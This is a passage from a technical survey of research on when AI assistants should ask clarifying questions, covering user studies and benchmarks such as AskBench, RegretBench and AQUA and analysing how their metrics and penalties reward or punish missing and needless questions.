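*Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* directly compares clarifying questions with answers that cover every reading. For each of 100 ambiguous questions, three paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, said whether they would rather get the answers to every reading at once or reply to a clarifying question and then get only the answer that fits. A majority preferred the clarifying question in 59 cases and the full set of answers in 33, and the other 8 had no majority. Workers who chose the clarifying question called it easy to use, concise and interactive, while those who chose all the answers found them clearer and more specific.

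The sample contained equal numbers of questions with two, three, four, five and more than five readings, so 60% had at least four, whereas the dataset as a whole averages about three. The share of workers who preferred to be asked was much the same at every number of readings, so the extra questions with many readings do not seem to have favoured clarifying questions, even though long lists are tedious.

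Unanimous verdicts did show a difference. All three workers preferred the clarifying question in 23 cases, whatever the number of readings. All three preferred the full set of answers in only 5 cases, none with more than three readings. Five is few, but if the number of readings made no difference, there would be only about a 1% chance that all five came from the 40% of the sample with three or fewer readings.

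The previous section assumed that reading a second sales figure burdens the user less (*k* = 0.10) than replying to a question (*c* = 0.15). These workers seem to have leaned toward the opposite view, even when there were only two readings. But they didn't need any of the answers, so they had little reason to mind a delay. They also disagreed with one another on most of the questions, and the test did not offer them a stated assumption as an option.

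People who need an answer can still welcome questions first. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a Google project, recruited people with health questions of their own. In the first study, 8 of 10 participants preferred a chatbot that asked questions for four turns before answering over one that answered immediately. Some compared using the chatbot that asked questions to talking to a doctor.

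In the second study, clarifying questions appeared inside long answers, sometimes in the middle, and only one of ten participants replied to them directly. One participant took them for "rhetorical questions". People may therefore treat a response that combines an answer with a question as only an answer if the question is easy to miss.

In the last study, 130 people used both a standard chatbot, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a version trained to ask questions. The trained version showed its questions in one column and its best answer so far in another. Participants found it more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but on average they had no preference for which to use in future. The layout may explain part of the difference in ratings, because the standard chatbot had only one column.

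### Satisfaction with systems that ask

Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL*, come closest to comparing clarifying questions with stated assumptions. Fourteen physicians queried a hospital database through two interfaces. When a request was ambiguous, one interface guessed the meaning and explained its interpretation along with the answer, and the other asked a clarifying question. The interface that asked scored 85.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and the one that guessed scored 68.2. Thirteen physicians found the interface that asked much more satisfying, and ten trusted its results more.

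The interface that asked clarifying questions also let physicians ask follow-up questions and suggested some, while the single-answer interface did neither. Physicians complained mainly that they couldn't check or refine a result in the single-answer interface, so the study can't show how much of the preference was due to clarifying questions. Some physicians complained of too many clarifying questions, and two said they would still use the single-answer interface for simple requests.

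In the logs, which include seven more health professionals from pilot studies, the system asked for clarification after 24.8% of requests that participants wrote themselves and 1.8% of those that the researchers had written in advance. Of 42 clarification exchanges, 36 ended after one reply and four took two or three. The other two came at the end of a session, and the user never replied.

Satisfaction can have a side effect. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half first answered two questions about their preferences, and the other half got a recommendation straight away. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke one of the stated requirements.

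| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time spent reading the response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty responses in which the user named the fault | 38% | 30% |

People who had answered questions were somewhat happier, but they read responses more quickly and accepted more faulty ones. They named 23% of the faults in the parts of the decision that a question had covered, compared with 37% elsewhere. For example, a user who said they wanted to install the lock themselves might get a lock suited to that and miss that delivery would take two weeks when the deadline was one.

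Some of the difference between the two groups arose because, without questions, the system chose the user's preferences at random, so people had more reason to reject a response they simply didn't like. The drop in named faults from 38% to 30% could also be due to chance. Still, Zheng and colleagues give a reason to add a term to the previous section's loss formulas for users who stop checking after being asked a question. Their participants did not have to live with the recommendations, so people with a real lock to buy might check more carefully.

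### People at work

Hypothetical choices by paid participants are weak evidence of how much a question burdens someone who is busy. Tsvilodub and colleagues' first experiment took about three minutes and paid £0.45. Its participants had no deadline, no other work to return to and no damage to repair after a wrong guess. Such a test also cannot show whether people would tolerate a tenth question in one day, stop reading the questions, or give up on the system.

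The largest record of ordinary users comes from web search. In *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020) analysed 74.6 million occasions when Bing showed a question with clickable answers above its results. Users clicked about half as often when a query had several meanings as when it had one meaning with several aspects, probably because one meaning usually dominates and the top result already covers it. "What are you trying to do?" drew several times as many clicks as "Which ... do you mean?"

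Dissatisfaction, measured by signs such as quickly leaving a result or rewording the search, was 16.6% lower in sessions where people used Bing's clarifying questions than in Bing searches overall. But these users had chosen to click, and Bing asked only about some queries, so the two groups are not comparable. People could also ignore the question and read the results just below it, so it imposed less on them than an assistant that waits for a reply.

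Programmers may take longer to recover from a clarifying question than to answer it. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an on-screen interruption while fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes during work on architecture or security. Those figures are for interruptions in general, and a developer already watching the agent would presumably lose less time. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, 57% said they watch their coding agent's output and step in when needed. Among those who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task, 66% wanted it to check with them when instructions were ambiguous.

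These are again stated wishes, and none of the studies in this section compared how often people give up with and without clarifying questions. Usage logs could help with that comparison. For example, *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real conversations with coding agents, records both agents stopping to ask and users interrupting them. But agents tend to ask when a task is unclear, and unclear tasks may be more likely to fail whether or not the agent asks. A fair test would have to randomize whether the agent asks.

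## How do benchmarks count missing and needless questions?

The simplest way to score clarification is to check only whether the model asked a question. Each test item has a label for whether it needs one, and the grader compares that label with what the model did. *Under-asking* means answering when a question would have been worth the trouble to the user, and *over-asking* means asking when it would not. Benchmarks use the label as a proxy for whether a question is worth the trouble.

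### The four outcomes

If an item needs a question, asking is a true positive (TP) and answering is a false negative (FN). If it doesn't, asking is a false positive (FP) and answering is a true negative (TN). Benchmarks combine the four counts into several scores:

- *Accuracy* is the share of all decisions that match the label, (TP + TN) / all items.
- *Precision* is the share of the model's questions that were needed, TP / (TP + FP).
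- *Recall* is the share of needed questions that the model asked, TP / (TP + FN).
- *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which works out to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).
- *Balanced accuracy* is the average of recall and the share of clear items that the model answered, TN / (TN + FP).

Suppose a test has 100 items, of which 20 are ambiguous and need a question. The table compares three policies. Two choose whether to ask without regard to the item, and the third is selective, asking on 15 of the 20 ambiguous items and 10 of the 80 clear ones.

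| Policy | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 20% | 20% | 100% | 0.33 | 50% |
| Never ask | 0 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 80% | undefined | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| Selective | 15 | 5 | 10 | 70 | 85% | 60% | 75% | 0.67 | 81% |

Never asking scores almost as high on accuracy as the selective policy, because most items are clear. *CLAIM* reports F1 next to accuracy for this reason. But F1 leaves out the true negatives, so it depends heavily on the mix of clear and ambiguous items. Always asking gets an F1 of 0.33 when a fifth of the items are ambiguous and 0.67 when half are. In the AmbigQA sample that Su and Cardie used, 575 of 1,000 questions are ambiguous, so always asking would get 0.73. When every item is ambiguous, always asking gets a perfect score on accuracy, precision, recall and F1, and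 balanced accuracy can't be computed.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) scores a model by the share of ambiguous queries on which it asks a clarifying question, minus the share of clear queries on which it does. Always asking and never asking both score zero. The score equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. A version of the paper's model trained without its two special rewards asked on 8.7% of ambiguous queries and 3.5% of clear ones, a difference of only 5.2 percentage points.

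The counts also depend on what the grader accepts as a question. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) gives credit only if the question targets the ambiguity. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) builds its test from shopping dialogues in which a phrase such as "that jacket" may fit several objects. For Qwen2.5-7B with no special instructions, its grader used a looser rule and counted any reply that ended with a question mark or began with a question word. By that rule, the model asked on 52% of the clear items and only 26% of the ambiguous ones, which is worse than chance at telling them apart. Most of these "questions" were offers to put an item in the cart or to help with something else.

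### Why a test needs clear items

*AmbiSteer* illustrates what a test without clear items would miss. Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) tried to make models that answer questions about images respond better to ambiguous questions, such as "What is the man holding?" when the picture shows several men. They combined a written instruction with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state as it writes. They tested on two datasets, each with 300 ambiguous and 300 clear items. The desired response to an ambiguous item was a clarifying question in one dataset and a list of answers in the other.

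On the dataset that called for questions, the instruction alone made Qwen3-VL-8B ask questions on 44% of the ambiguous items. Adding steering raised this to 92%, but the model also asked about most of the clear items, so the share of all items it handled properly fell from 63% to 51%. Across three models and both datasets, the instruction and steering together produced the desired behaviour on 86.4% of ambiguous items, but also produced it on 66.3% of clear ones, where it was unwanted. Adding a small classifier that reversed the steering on items it predicted to be clear lowered these rates to 73.6% and 17.0%.

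Later turns in a conversation can also supply a benchmark with items that call for an answer. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) started with 1,020 ambiguous queries, 85 for each of 12 kinds of ambiguity. A language model played six types of user for each query, which produced 6,120 short dialogues. Every opening query is ambiguous, so the correct first move is always to ask, and accuracy at this turn is the rate of asking. It ranged from 53.4% for Llama-3.1-8B to 89.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

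At the second turn, the model should answer if the user has either supplied the missing detail or refused to. It should ask another question if the user's reply is vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong. Since four of the six types of user call for another question, a model that always asked would score 66.7% at this turn, which is higher than the published average for o3.

The table regroups the published scores for seven of the ten models by what the user's reply called for. Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two columns.

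| Model | Correct when a question was due | Correct when an answer was due | Published average | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.4% | 54.7% | 77.1% | 71.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.1% | 36.2% | 74.8% | 65.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 73.6% | 76.8% | 74.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.8% | 31.6% | 72.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.7% | 55.0% | 72.1% | 67.8% |
| o3 | 68.2% | 56.2% | 64.2% | 62.2% |
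| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.5% | 84.8% | 57.9% | 64.6% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads Qwen2.5-7B by 17 points on the published average but by less than one point on balanced accuracy. Claude tends to ask needless questions, while Qwen tends to miss needed ones. The published average is higher for Claude because the benchmark's mix of users rewards asking more.

Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early. But at the second turn, eight of the ten models did worse when they should have answered than when they should have asked, so over-asking was the more common failure at that point. They also report that accuracy falls as a dialogue goes on, with GPT-4.1 dropping from 77.7% at the first turn to 56.9% at the second. For all ten models, however, the second-turn figure is close to the first-turn figure multiplied by the average in the table (for GPT-4.1, 0.777 × 0.721 = 0.560). This suggests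 that a second turn counts as correct only if the first one was too, in which case the score cannot rise from one turn to the next.

### Weighting the two errors

Accuracy, F1 and balanced accuracy don't include an explicit penalty for either mistake, but a benchmark can add one by weighting the errors differently. In the 100-item example, suppose a needless question has a penalty of 1 and a missing one has a penalty of *w*. The total penalty is then 80 for always asking, 20*w* for never asking, and 10 + 5*w* for the selective policy. The selective policy has the lowest penalty of the three when *w* is between about 0.7 and 14. If a missing question is more than 14 times as bad as a needless one, always asking is better, despite its balanced accuracy of 50%.

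Khebour and Krishnaswamy measured a reversal of this kind. Their test adds 1 point for a correct answer, subtracts 1 for a wrong one, and subtracts 0.1 for each question the model asks. About a third of the 2,483 items are ambiguous. They prompted Qwen2.5-7B with several policies, including one under which the model asks only when its confidence in a single object is below 60%.

| Policy | Correct answers | Questions per item | F1 for asking | Points per item |
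|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 79.2% | 0 | 0 | 0.584 |
| Always ask once | 89.2% | 1.00 | 0.479 | 0.684 |
| Ask when unsure | 84.5% | 0.44 | 0.749 | 0.646 |

The policy that asks when unsure has a much higher F1. It never asked a needless question, but it missed 40% of the ambiguous items. Asking every time still earned more points, because giving a wrong answer instead of a right one loses 2 points, the same as asking 20 questions. The two policies would tie if the penalty per question were about 0.17 points. With a higher penalty, the policy that asks when unsure would also earn more points.

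The same issue arises with much smaller numbers in *CLARA* (2026), which describes a system that answers questions about cancer genomics data. In a test of varied wordings, the paper reports that CLARA made 13 needless interruptions and no critical misses, meaning it never failed to ask when the choice of reading would have changed the result. A machine-learning system interrupted far less often and was much more accurate overall, but had one critical miss. CLARA is the better choice if a critical miss is more than 13 times as bad as a needless interruption. But a single miss is weak evidence, since a slightly different set of questions might have produced none or three.

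Weights can also be part of training. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) subtract 2 points when a model answers before the last turn and 0.8 when it asks a question that addresses no missing detail. They chose these values by hand and did not test how much the results depend on them. Dutta and colleagues increase the penalty for an irrelevant question as the conversation goes on, because they think a model needs more freedom to ask at the start.

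### A fixed allowance of questions

Zhang and Choi argue that how often to ask depends on the stakes and the user, so the decision shouldn't be scored as a yes-or-no classification. They let each system ask about a fixed share of the items, *b*%, and set no penalty per question. The system scores every item by how much a question would help, the *b*% with the highest scores receive a clarifying question and its answer, and the test measures accuracy on the whole set. If *b* is 10 in the 100-item example, a perfect system would use all ten questions on ambiguous items, and a system choosing at random would use roughly two of its ten on them.

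Intent-Sim scores a request by generating a clarifying question, sampling ten replies a user might give, grouping replies with the same meaning, and measuring how widely the replies spread across the groups. If nearly all the replies agree, the request probably has one dominant reading and a clarifying question would be unnecessary.

The results give the improvement at each allowance as a percentage of the gain from clarifying every item. Choosing items at random would achieve 10%, 20% and 30% of that gain on average.

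| Setting, with Intent-Sim | 10% allowance | 20% allowance | 30% allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, question answering | 17% | 29% | 49% |
| GPT-3, translation | 13% | 21% | 24% |
| Llama 2 13B, question answering | 11% | 17% | 37% |
| Llama 2 7B, inference between sentences | 24% | 24% | 15% |

The advantage over random choice appears in only some settings, and the models are very old. For GPT-3 on question answering, clarifying everything would add only about five percentage points of accuracy, so the 49% amounts to a little over two points. In the last row, clarifying the third tenth of the questions lowered accuracy, because Llama 2 7B sometimes answered correctly without the clarification and incorrectly with it.

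A fixed allowance of questions tests whether a system can rank items by their need for a question, but not whether it can tell when to stop asking, because every system uses the full allowance. If every request is clear, the right number of questions is zero, but a 10% allowance would still require an assistant to ask about one request in ten. The method also needs the whole batch of items in advance, whereas a deployed assistant has to decide about each request as it arrives.

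### Checkpoints that a question must hit

Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, AskBench, checks both whether the tested model asked and what it found out. Another language model takes a complete exam question, removes important details or makes them vague, and lists what is missing as checkpoints. For example, one original question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain. The degraded version says only that a patient has chest pain, and the checkpoints include his age, medical history, the sudden onset and the ECG details.

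The main set, AskMind, has 400 such items, 100 each from four collections covering mathematics, medicine, general reasoning and graduate-level science. A second set of 400 instead adds confident false claims to the question, and the model must correct them. The tested model has three turns and must answer on the last. Another language model plays the user, reveals only the details the tested model asks for, and grades the answer.

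AskBench reports accuracy, *coverage* (the share of items where the model resolved every checkpoint before answering) and *redundant questioning* (the share where it asked another question after resolving them all). The table shows these for AskMind. The last two columns come from IN3, a separate set of vague and clear tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Redundant questioning | Asks on vague tasks (IN3) | Answers clear tasks directly (IN3) |
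|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0% | 11.8% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 11.8% | 0% | 17.7% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% | 64.7% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on missing details | 61.5% | 67.9% | 3.0% | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on false claims | 61.7% | 80.7% | 14.1% | 100% | 50.0% |

Training let a small model outperform two much larger ones. The checkpoints show that it did so by uncovering far more of the missing details. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 86% and 95% on the four full collections, so the missing details lowered its score a great deal.

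The zeros for redundant questioning are limited evidence that models avoid needless questions, because a question counts as redundant only after the model has resolved every checkpoint. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 did that on about one item in eight, so they had no opportunity to ask a redundant question on the rest. Every AskMind item also lacks something, so AskMind doesn't test whether a model interrupts people whose requests are complete.

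IN3 fills that gap, and the trained models look worse on it than the untrained one. Both asked questions before answering at least three in eight of the clear tasks, while the untrained model always answered those directly. The untrained model's balanced accuracy is 82%, against 78% and 75% for the trained ones. The published rates are all multiples of 1/17 or 1/8, which suggests there were only 17 vague tasks and 8 clear ones, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

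Zhao and colleagues also ran a stricter version, in which the model must ask a question on the first of two turns and answer on the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on AskMind fell from 56.7% to 5.5%. On the false-claims set, it answered on the first turn in 387 of 400 cases and scored 1%, although it corrected all the false claims in 73.5% of them. Scores this low mainly measure whether a model follows the turn-taking rule.

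### Four levels instead of two labels

All these tests treat asking and answering as the only options, or nearly so. Jang and Kim (2026), in *AQUA*, divide questions about images into four levels and assign a response strategy to each:

| Level | Example | Correct strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Unambiguous | "What food is on the baking tray?", with one tray | Answer directly |
| 1. Low-level referential ambiguity | "What toppings are on this?", with one prominent hot dog | Infer the object from context and answer |
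| 2. Multiple valid interpretations | "What is this player doing right now?", with two players | Answer for each of the two or three candidates |
| 3. High-level ambiguity | "What shape is this furniture?", in a room full of furniture | Ask a clarifying question |

The number of prominent objects in an image determines which of the ambiguous levels it belongs to. An object is prominent if it scores above 0.6 on a formula that gives 70% of the weight to its size and 30% to its position relative to the centre of the image. Level 1 images have one such object, Level 2 images have two or three, and Level 3 images have five or more. GPT-5 wrote the questions and answers, and GPT-5-mini and human annotators removed unsuitable ones. The test set has 900 items per level.

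GPT-5-mini also graded the responses. It judged which strategy a response followed, separately from whether the facts were right.

| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5, told about the four strategies | 94.6% | 59.0% | 10.7% | 4.8% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.0% | 5.2% | 4.4% | 0.9% | 27.4% |
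| Qwen2.5-VL-3B before training | 97.1% | 0.1% | 33.3% | 0.8% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B after training | 99.6% | 77.0% | 82.2% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| InternVL3-2B before training | 96.0% | 2.3% | 3.6% | 1.9% | 26.0% |
| InternVL3-2B after training | 98.8% | 80.0% | 59.7% | 78.0% | 79.1% |

The near-zero scores at Level 1 are odd, since the right response is also a single answer. But the reference answer for the hot dog first explains that "this" means the main item in the picture, much like a stated assumption, and then names the toppings. The grader apparently classifies a bare "mustard and ketchup" as the Level 0 strategy and marks it wrong. A model that always gave a bare answer would score 25% under this rule, and 50% if the grader treated Levels 0 and 1 alike. Level 1 therefore seems to measure how a model words its answer more than what it decides to do about ambiguity. The failures at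 Levels 2 and 3 are more serious, because GPT-5 almost never listed the candidates or asked a clarifying question.

In the first stage of training, the models learned to imitate the reference responses. In the second, they responded to just 60 items and received 1 point for the right strategy, 0.7 if the response also contained a factual error, and 0 for the wrong strategy. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the second stage raised Level 2 from 61% to 82% but lowered Level 1 from 92% to 77%. About one response in five still contained something the image didn't support, roughly the same share as before training.

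### Who decides that an item needs a question?

People often disagree with the labels at Levels 2 and 3. Jang and Kim showed 50 items from each level to three annotators, who chose between answering, listing and asking. The majority chose the labelled strategy for 98 of the 100 items at Levels 0 and 1, but for only 32 of 50 at each of Levels 2 and 3. Many of the disputed items had three or four candidates, so a list would be getting long but still readable. The trained Qwen model matched the labels at Levels 2 and 3 more often than people did, so it learned, at least in part, this benchmark's convention for when to ask instead of listing.

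In *ECLAIR* (2025), if the first three annotators disagreed about whether a query needed clarification, a fourth judged it, and a fifth broke any remaining tie. A label can therefore rest on a vote of three to two and count as much in the score as a unanimous one. Luo and colleagues report moderate agreement between their two annotators (86% of decisions, with a kappa of 0.60, which corrects for chance), but these decisions were about whether to keep an item in the dataset. In their benchmark, the type of simulated user determined whether a second question was due.

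Tests that remove information from a complete question are labelled automatically, on the assumption that the altered question can't be answered well. That assumption is often wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro resolved every AskMind checkpoint on only 12% of items but answered 57% correctly, so on at least 44% of items it reached the correct answer without some detail labelled necessary. Some of these were probably lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Riedler and colleagues used a language model to blur clear questions for one of their datasets, and found that a fair number of the resulting "ambiguous" items weren't really ambiguous. Some mislabelled items may remain after their relabelling.

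Whether a clarifying question is needed can also depend on the retrieved documents or the model being tested. Su and Cardie call a user's question unambiguous if it has one clear reading given the documents retrieved for it, so a different search could change the label. *What Is a Clarification?* builds a separate reference set of possible answers for each model. The same request can then need a clarifying question from one model but not from another, which is sensible for a user but makes it harder to compare models.

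Even when annotators fully agree on the readings, a yes-or-no label doesn't record the loss from each response. Under the losses assumed earlier for "Total the sales for last month", giving both totals is best on a screen and asking is best by voice. A benchmark that labels the item "needs a question" would count giving both totals as a miss in both settings. Annotators who see only the instruction's wording have to guess the losses, and their guesses may differ.

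Reporting the two error rates separately lets readers apply their own penalties and their own mix of requests. The selective policy in the 100-item example misses 25% of the needed questions and asks on 12.5% of the clear items. If a missing question has a penalty of 4 and a needless one a penalty of 1, the selective policy's average penalty on that test is 0.30 per item, against 0.80 for never asking or always asking. But if only 2% of real requests need a question, the average penalty is 0.14 per request for the selective policy and 0.08 for never asking.

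## How is a whole conversation scored?

Some benchmarks score the conversation as a whole, because checking each decision to ask or answer can't show whether the conversation went well. A model may ask a sensible question and then misread the reply, or ask three questions where one would have been enough. These benchmarks give a simulated user a reading of the instruction that is hidden from the model and let the model ask questions until it commits to an answer. The score is the value of the outcome minus a penalty for the conversation.

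Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a simple formula in which a conversation's score is correctness minus α times effort. Correctness runs from 0 to 1, effort is the number of questions and corrections, and α is the penalty for each one. They compare methods over a range of α values, whereas most benchmarks set a single penalty in advance, and their rankings depend on it. With Llama-3.1-8B, and when the model's first answer was final, their system REVOIR scored best whenever α was above 0.008.

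### Reward and regret in RegretBench

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen et al., 2026) introduces RegretBench, a benchmark built from 6,664 ambiguous requests. Of these, 377 are product searches and the rest are factual questions. For each request, the benchmark stores the possible readings and the features that distinguish them, such as a contestant's gender. Ta and colleagues dropped requests with one dominant reading, such as "What is Neymar known for?", and kept ones like "Where is Fort Amsterdam located?", since several forts share that name.

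A conversation runs as follows:

1. The program picks a reading at random, with equal probabilities, and gives it to the simulated user.
2. The model sees only the request. It either answers or asks a question in its own words.
3. The program matches the question to a stored feature. If nothing matches, the question counts as unsupported and the model learns nothing from it.
4. If the question does match, the simulated user replies, usually with the right value of that feature.
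5. The model may ask up to five questions before it has to answer.
6. The program works out which reading the final answer fits and computes the reward.

The reward is

*R* = *U* − *C* − *P*.

*U* is 1 if the final answer fits the hidden reading and 0 otherwise. *C* is the number of tokens the model produced, multiplied by a constant. *P* is the sum of penalties for unsupported questions, questions asked after the reading is clear, uncertain or contradictory replies from the user, and failing to answer before the limit.

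*Regret* is the difference between the model's reward and that of a reference planner, a program that works directly with the stored readings and features. (The expected regret discussed earlier compares single actions instead.) *Normalised regret* divides this by the amount that clarification could have gained:

normalised regret = (*R* of planner − *R* of model) / (*R* of planner − *R* of best immediate answer).

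A value of 0 means the model did as well as the planner, 1 means it did no better than an immediate answer, and anything above 1 means it did worse.

Suppose both readings of item 1, "Total the sales for last month", are equally likely, and the token penalty is 0.04 for a short answer and 0.10 for a question followed by an answer. Answering at once then scores 0.50 − 0.04 = 0.46 on average, and asking first scores 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. If the planner scores 0.996, the model that asks has a regret of 0.096 and a normalised regret of 0.096 / 0.536 = 0.18.

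The table shows five of the 16 model configurations on the factual questions, with a cooperative simulated user.

| Model | Success | Questions | Token cost | Penalties | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.839 | 1.38 | 0.140 | 0.041 | 0.659 | 0.56 |
| GPT 4.1 | 0.793 | 1.20 | 0.113 | 0.021 | 0.658 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning off | 0.754 | 1.16 | 0.103 | 0.026 | 0.624 | 0.64 |
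| Llama 4 Scout | 0.795 | 2.14 | 0.219 | 0.137 | 0.439 | 0.97 |
| K2Think V2 | 0.745 | 4.08 | 4.584 | 0.476 | −4.236 | 8.75 |

GPT 4.1 and Llama 4 Scout find the right reading equally often, but Llama's reward is 0.22 lower. About half the difference comes from extra tokens and half from penalties, because Llama asks nearly twice as many questions and more of them go wrong. Llama is fourth of the 16 on success and fourteenth on reward. Its normalised regret of 0.97 means that, after deductions for tokens and penalties, its conversations scored hardly better than the best immediate answer.

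K2Think V2 gets the right reading in about three conversations out of four, yet its reward is far below zero, at −4.24. (Its published components add up to −4.32.) A model that gave a short wrong answer every time would score just below zero, well above K2Think V2, though few users would agree with that ranking. K2Think V2 asks 3.4 times as many questions as GPT 4.1, but its token penalty is about 40 times as high, so most of the penalty comes from the length of what it writes. The count covers all tokens on the assistant's side, which may include reasoning that the user never sees. If so, the score largely reflects computing costs. It does not count the user's effort in replying.

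The penalty per token also determines which model ranks higher when scores are close. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 4.1 are practically tied at the penalty Ta and colleagues chose. Gemini would lead by 0.728 to 0.715 if the penalty were halved, and GPT 4.1 would lead by 0.545 to 0.519 if it were doubled.

Plain regret tells us little that the reward doesn't. In 15 of the 16 rows, reward and regret add up to between 0.995 and 0.998, which is the planner's own score, so ranking models by regret gives nearly the same order as ranking them by reward. Normalised regret is more informative because it shows whether asking questions helped. In product search, Llama 4 Maverick did best of three models with a normalised regret of 0.99, while Grok 4.1 Fast had 2.01. On average, none of the three benefited noticeably from its questions.

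### Useful questions that earn a penalty

The method is weak at matching free-form questions to stored features. Ta and colleagues acknowledge that the program may mark a useful question as unsupported. In item 1, the stored feature would be the type of period, so "Do you mean February, or the past thirty days?" would match. "What is the report for?" might reveal the intended period just as well, but the program would probably find no match and penalize it.

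Ta and colleagues also tested prompts that gave models advice on clarifying. In one prompt, they warn against asking "Which person do you mean?" when a more specific feature, such as occupation or era, is available. People often ask each other that question, and a user could answer it easily. A question that covers several features also tends to count as unsupported, although it may save the user a turn.

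### Counting what would annoy a user

Dutta and colleagues count three kinds of mistake instead of calculating one reward. Their simulated user holds a short list of preferences, just enough to single out one reading. If the model gives an answer that conflicts with a preference, the user corrects it. If the model asks about a preference, the user states it. The user answers any other question with "Please proceed with your best judgment". The conversation ends when the answer fits every preference or after ten turns.

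Suppose the user in item 1 wants the past thirty days. The three counts work like this:

- *Wrong assumptions.* The model answers "120 units" and the user has to correct it, which adds 1.
- *Repeated questions.* The user has already asked for the past thirty days, and the model says, "Just to confirm, not February?" This adds 1.
- *Irrelevant questions.* The model asks whether to include returns, which the user has no preference about. This adds 0.5 at the start of the conversation and 1 once the user has explained the period.

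The weight of an irrelevant question is 1 / *N*^(1 − *r*/*n*), where *N* is the number of readings, *n* is the number of preferences and *r* is the number of preferences already settled. The weight rises as the user's intention becomes clear. With four readings and two preferences, it is 0.25 when neither preference is settled, 0.5 when one is and 1 when both are.

A conversation is clean if all three counts are zero. The table shows how GPT-5.4 did on AmbigQA under different instructions.

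| Instruction | Accuracy | Turns | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Clean conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 1.90 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Consider whether to ask | 65.7% | 1.96 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 30.3% |
| Ask when simulated replies vary (Intent-Sim) | 62.0% | 1.85 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 29.6% |
| Always ask | 59.8% | 4.20 | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
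| Tuned prompt | 64.7% | 2.10 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

Telling the model to clarify every ambiguity and make no assumptions removed about two thirds of the wrong assumptions but more than doubled the length of the conversation. This instruction was extreme, and the model often kept asking about finer details of a point the user had already settled. The harm varied with the task, and on a benchmark of chart requests the same instruction raised the share of clean conversations from 19.9% to 29.6%.

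To produce the tuned prompt, an automated coding assistant looked for recurring mistakes in 600 earlier conversations on the same three benchmarks used for testing, and wrote rules to prevent them. One rule is to treat every reply as final, and another is to ask about all the ambiguities in one turn. RegretBench's matching program might well penalise a question written that way.

The 31.8% figure with no instruction is almost exactly what a model could get without asking anything. The test has one item per reading, so a model that never asks can have a clean conversation on at most 1,142 of the 3,649 items on average, or 31.3%. The tuned prompt improves on guessing by about eight percentage points. Guessing would do better on real requests, where some readings are much more common than others. RegretBench also gives every reading the same probability, so both tests make asking look more valuable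 than it often is in practice.

Dutta and colleagues call the tuned prompt Pareto-optimal, which means that no other option is at least as good on all three counts and better on one. But the same is true of every row except "Consider whether to ask". The best choice depends on how bad a wrong assumption is compared with a repeated question. If they are equally bad, the three counts add up to 0.95 with no instruction and 0.94 with the tuned prompt, practically a tie. If a wrong assumption is more than about six times as bad, always asking has the lowest total. In between, the tuned prompt is best.

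### What happens to hedged answers

Neither method gives much credit for a hedged answer. Suppose again that the user in item 1 wants the past thirty days.

| Response | RegretBench | Dutta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Silent answer: 120 | Fails, and the conversation ends | One wrong assumption, which the user corrects |
| Stated assumption: February, 120 | Fails, at a slightly higher token cost | One wrong assumption, which the user corrects |
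| Question, then 134 | Succeeds, minus the token cost | Clean |
| Multi-reading answer: 120 and 134 | Has no single final reading to match | Counts as two attempts, one of them wrong |

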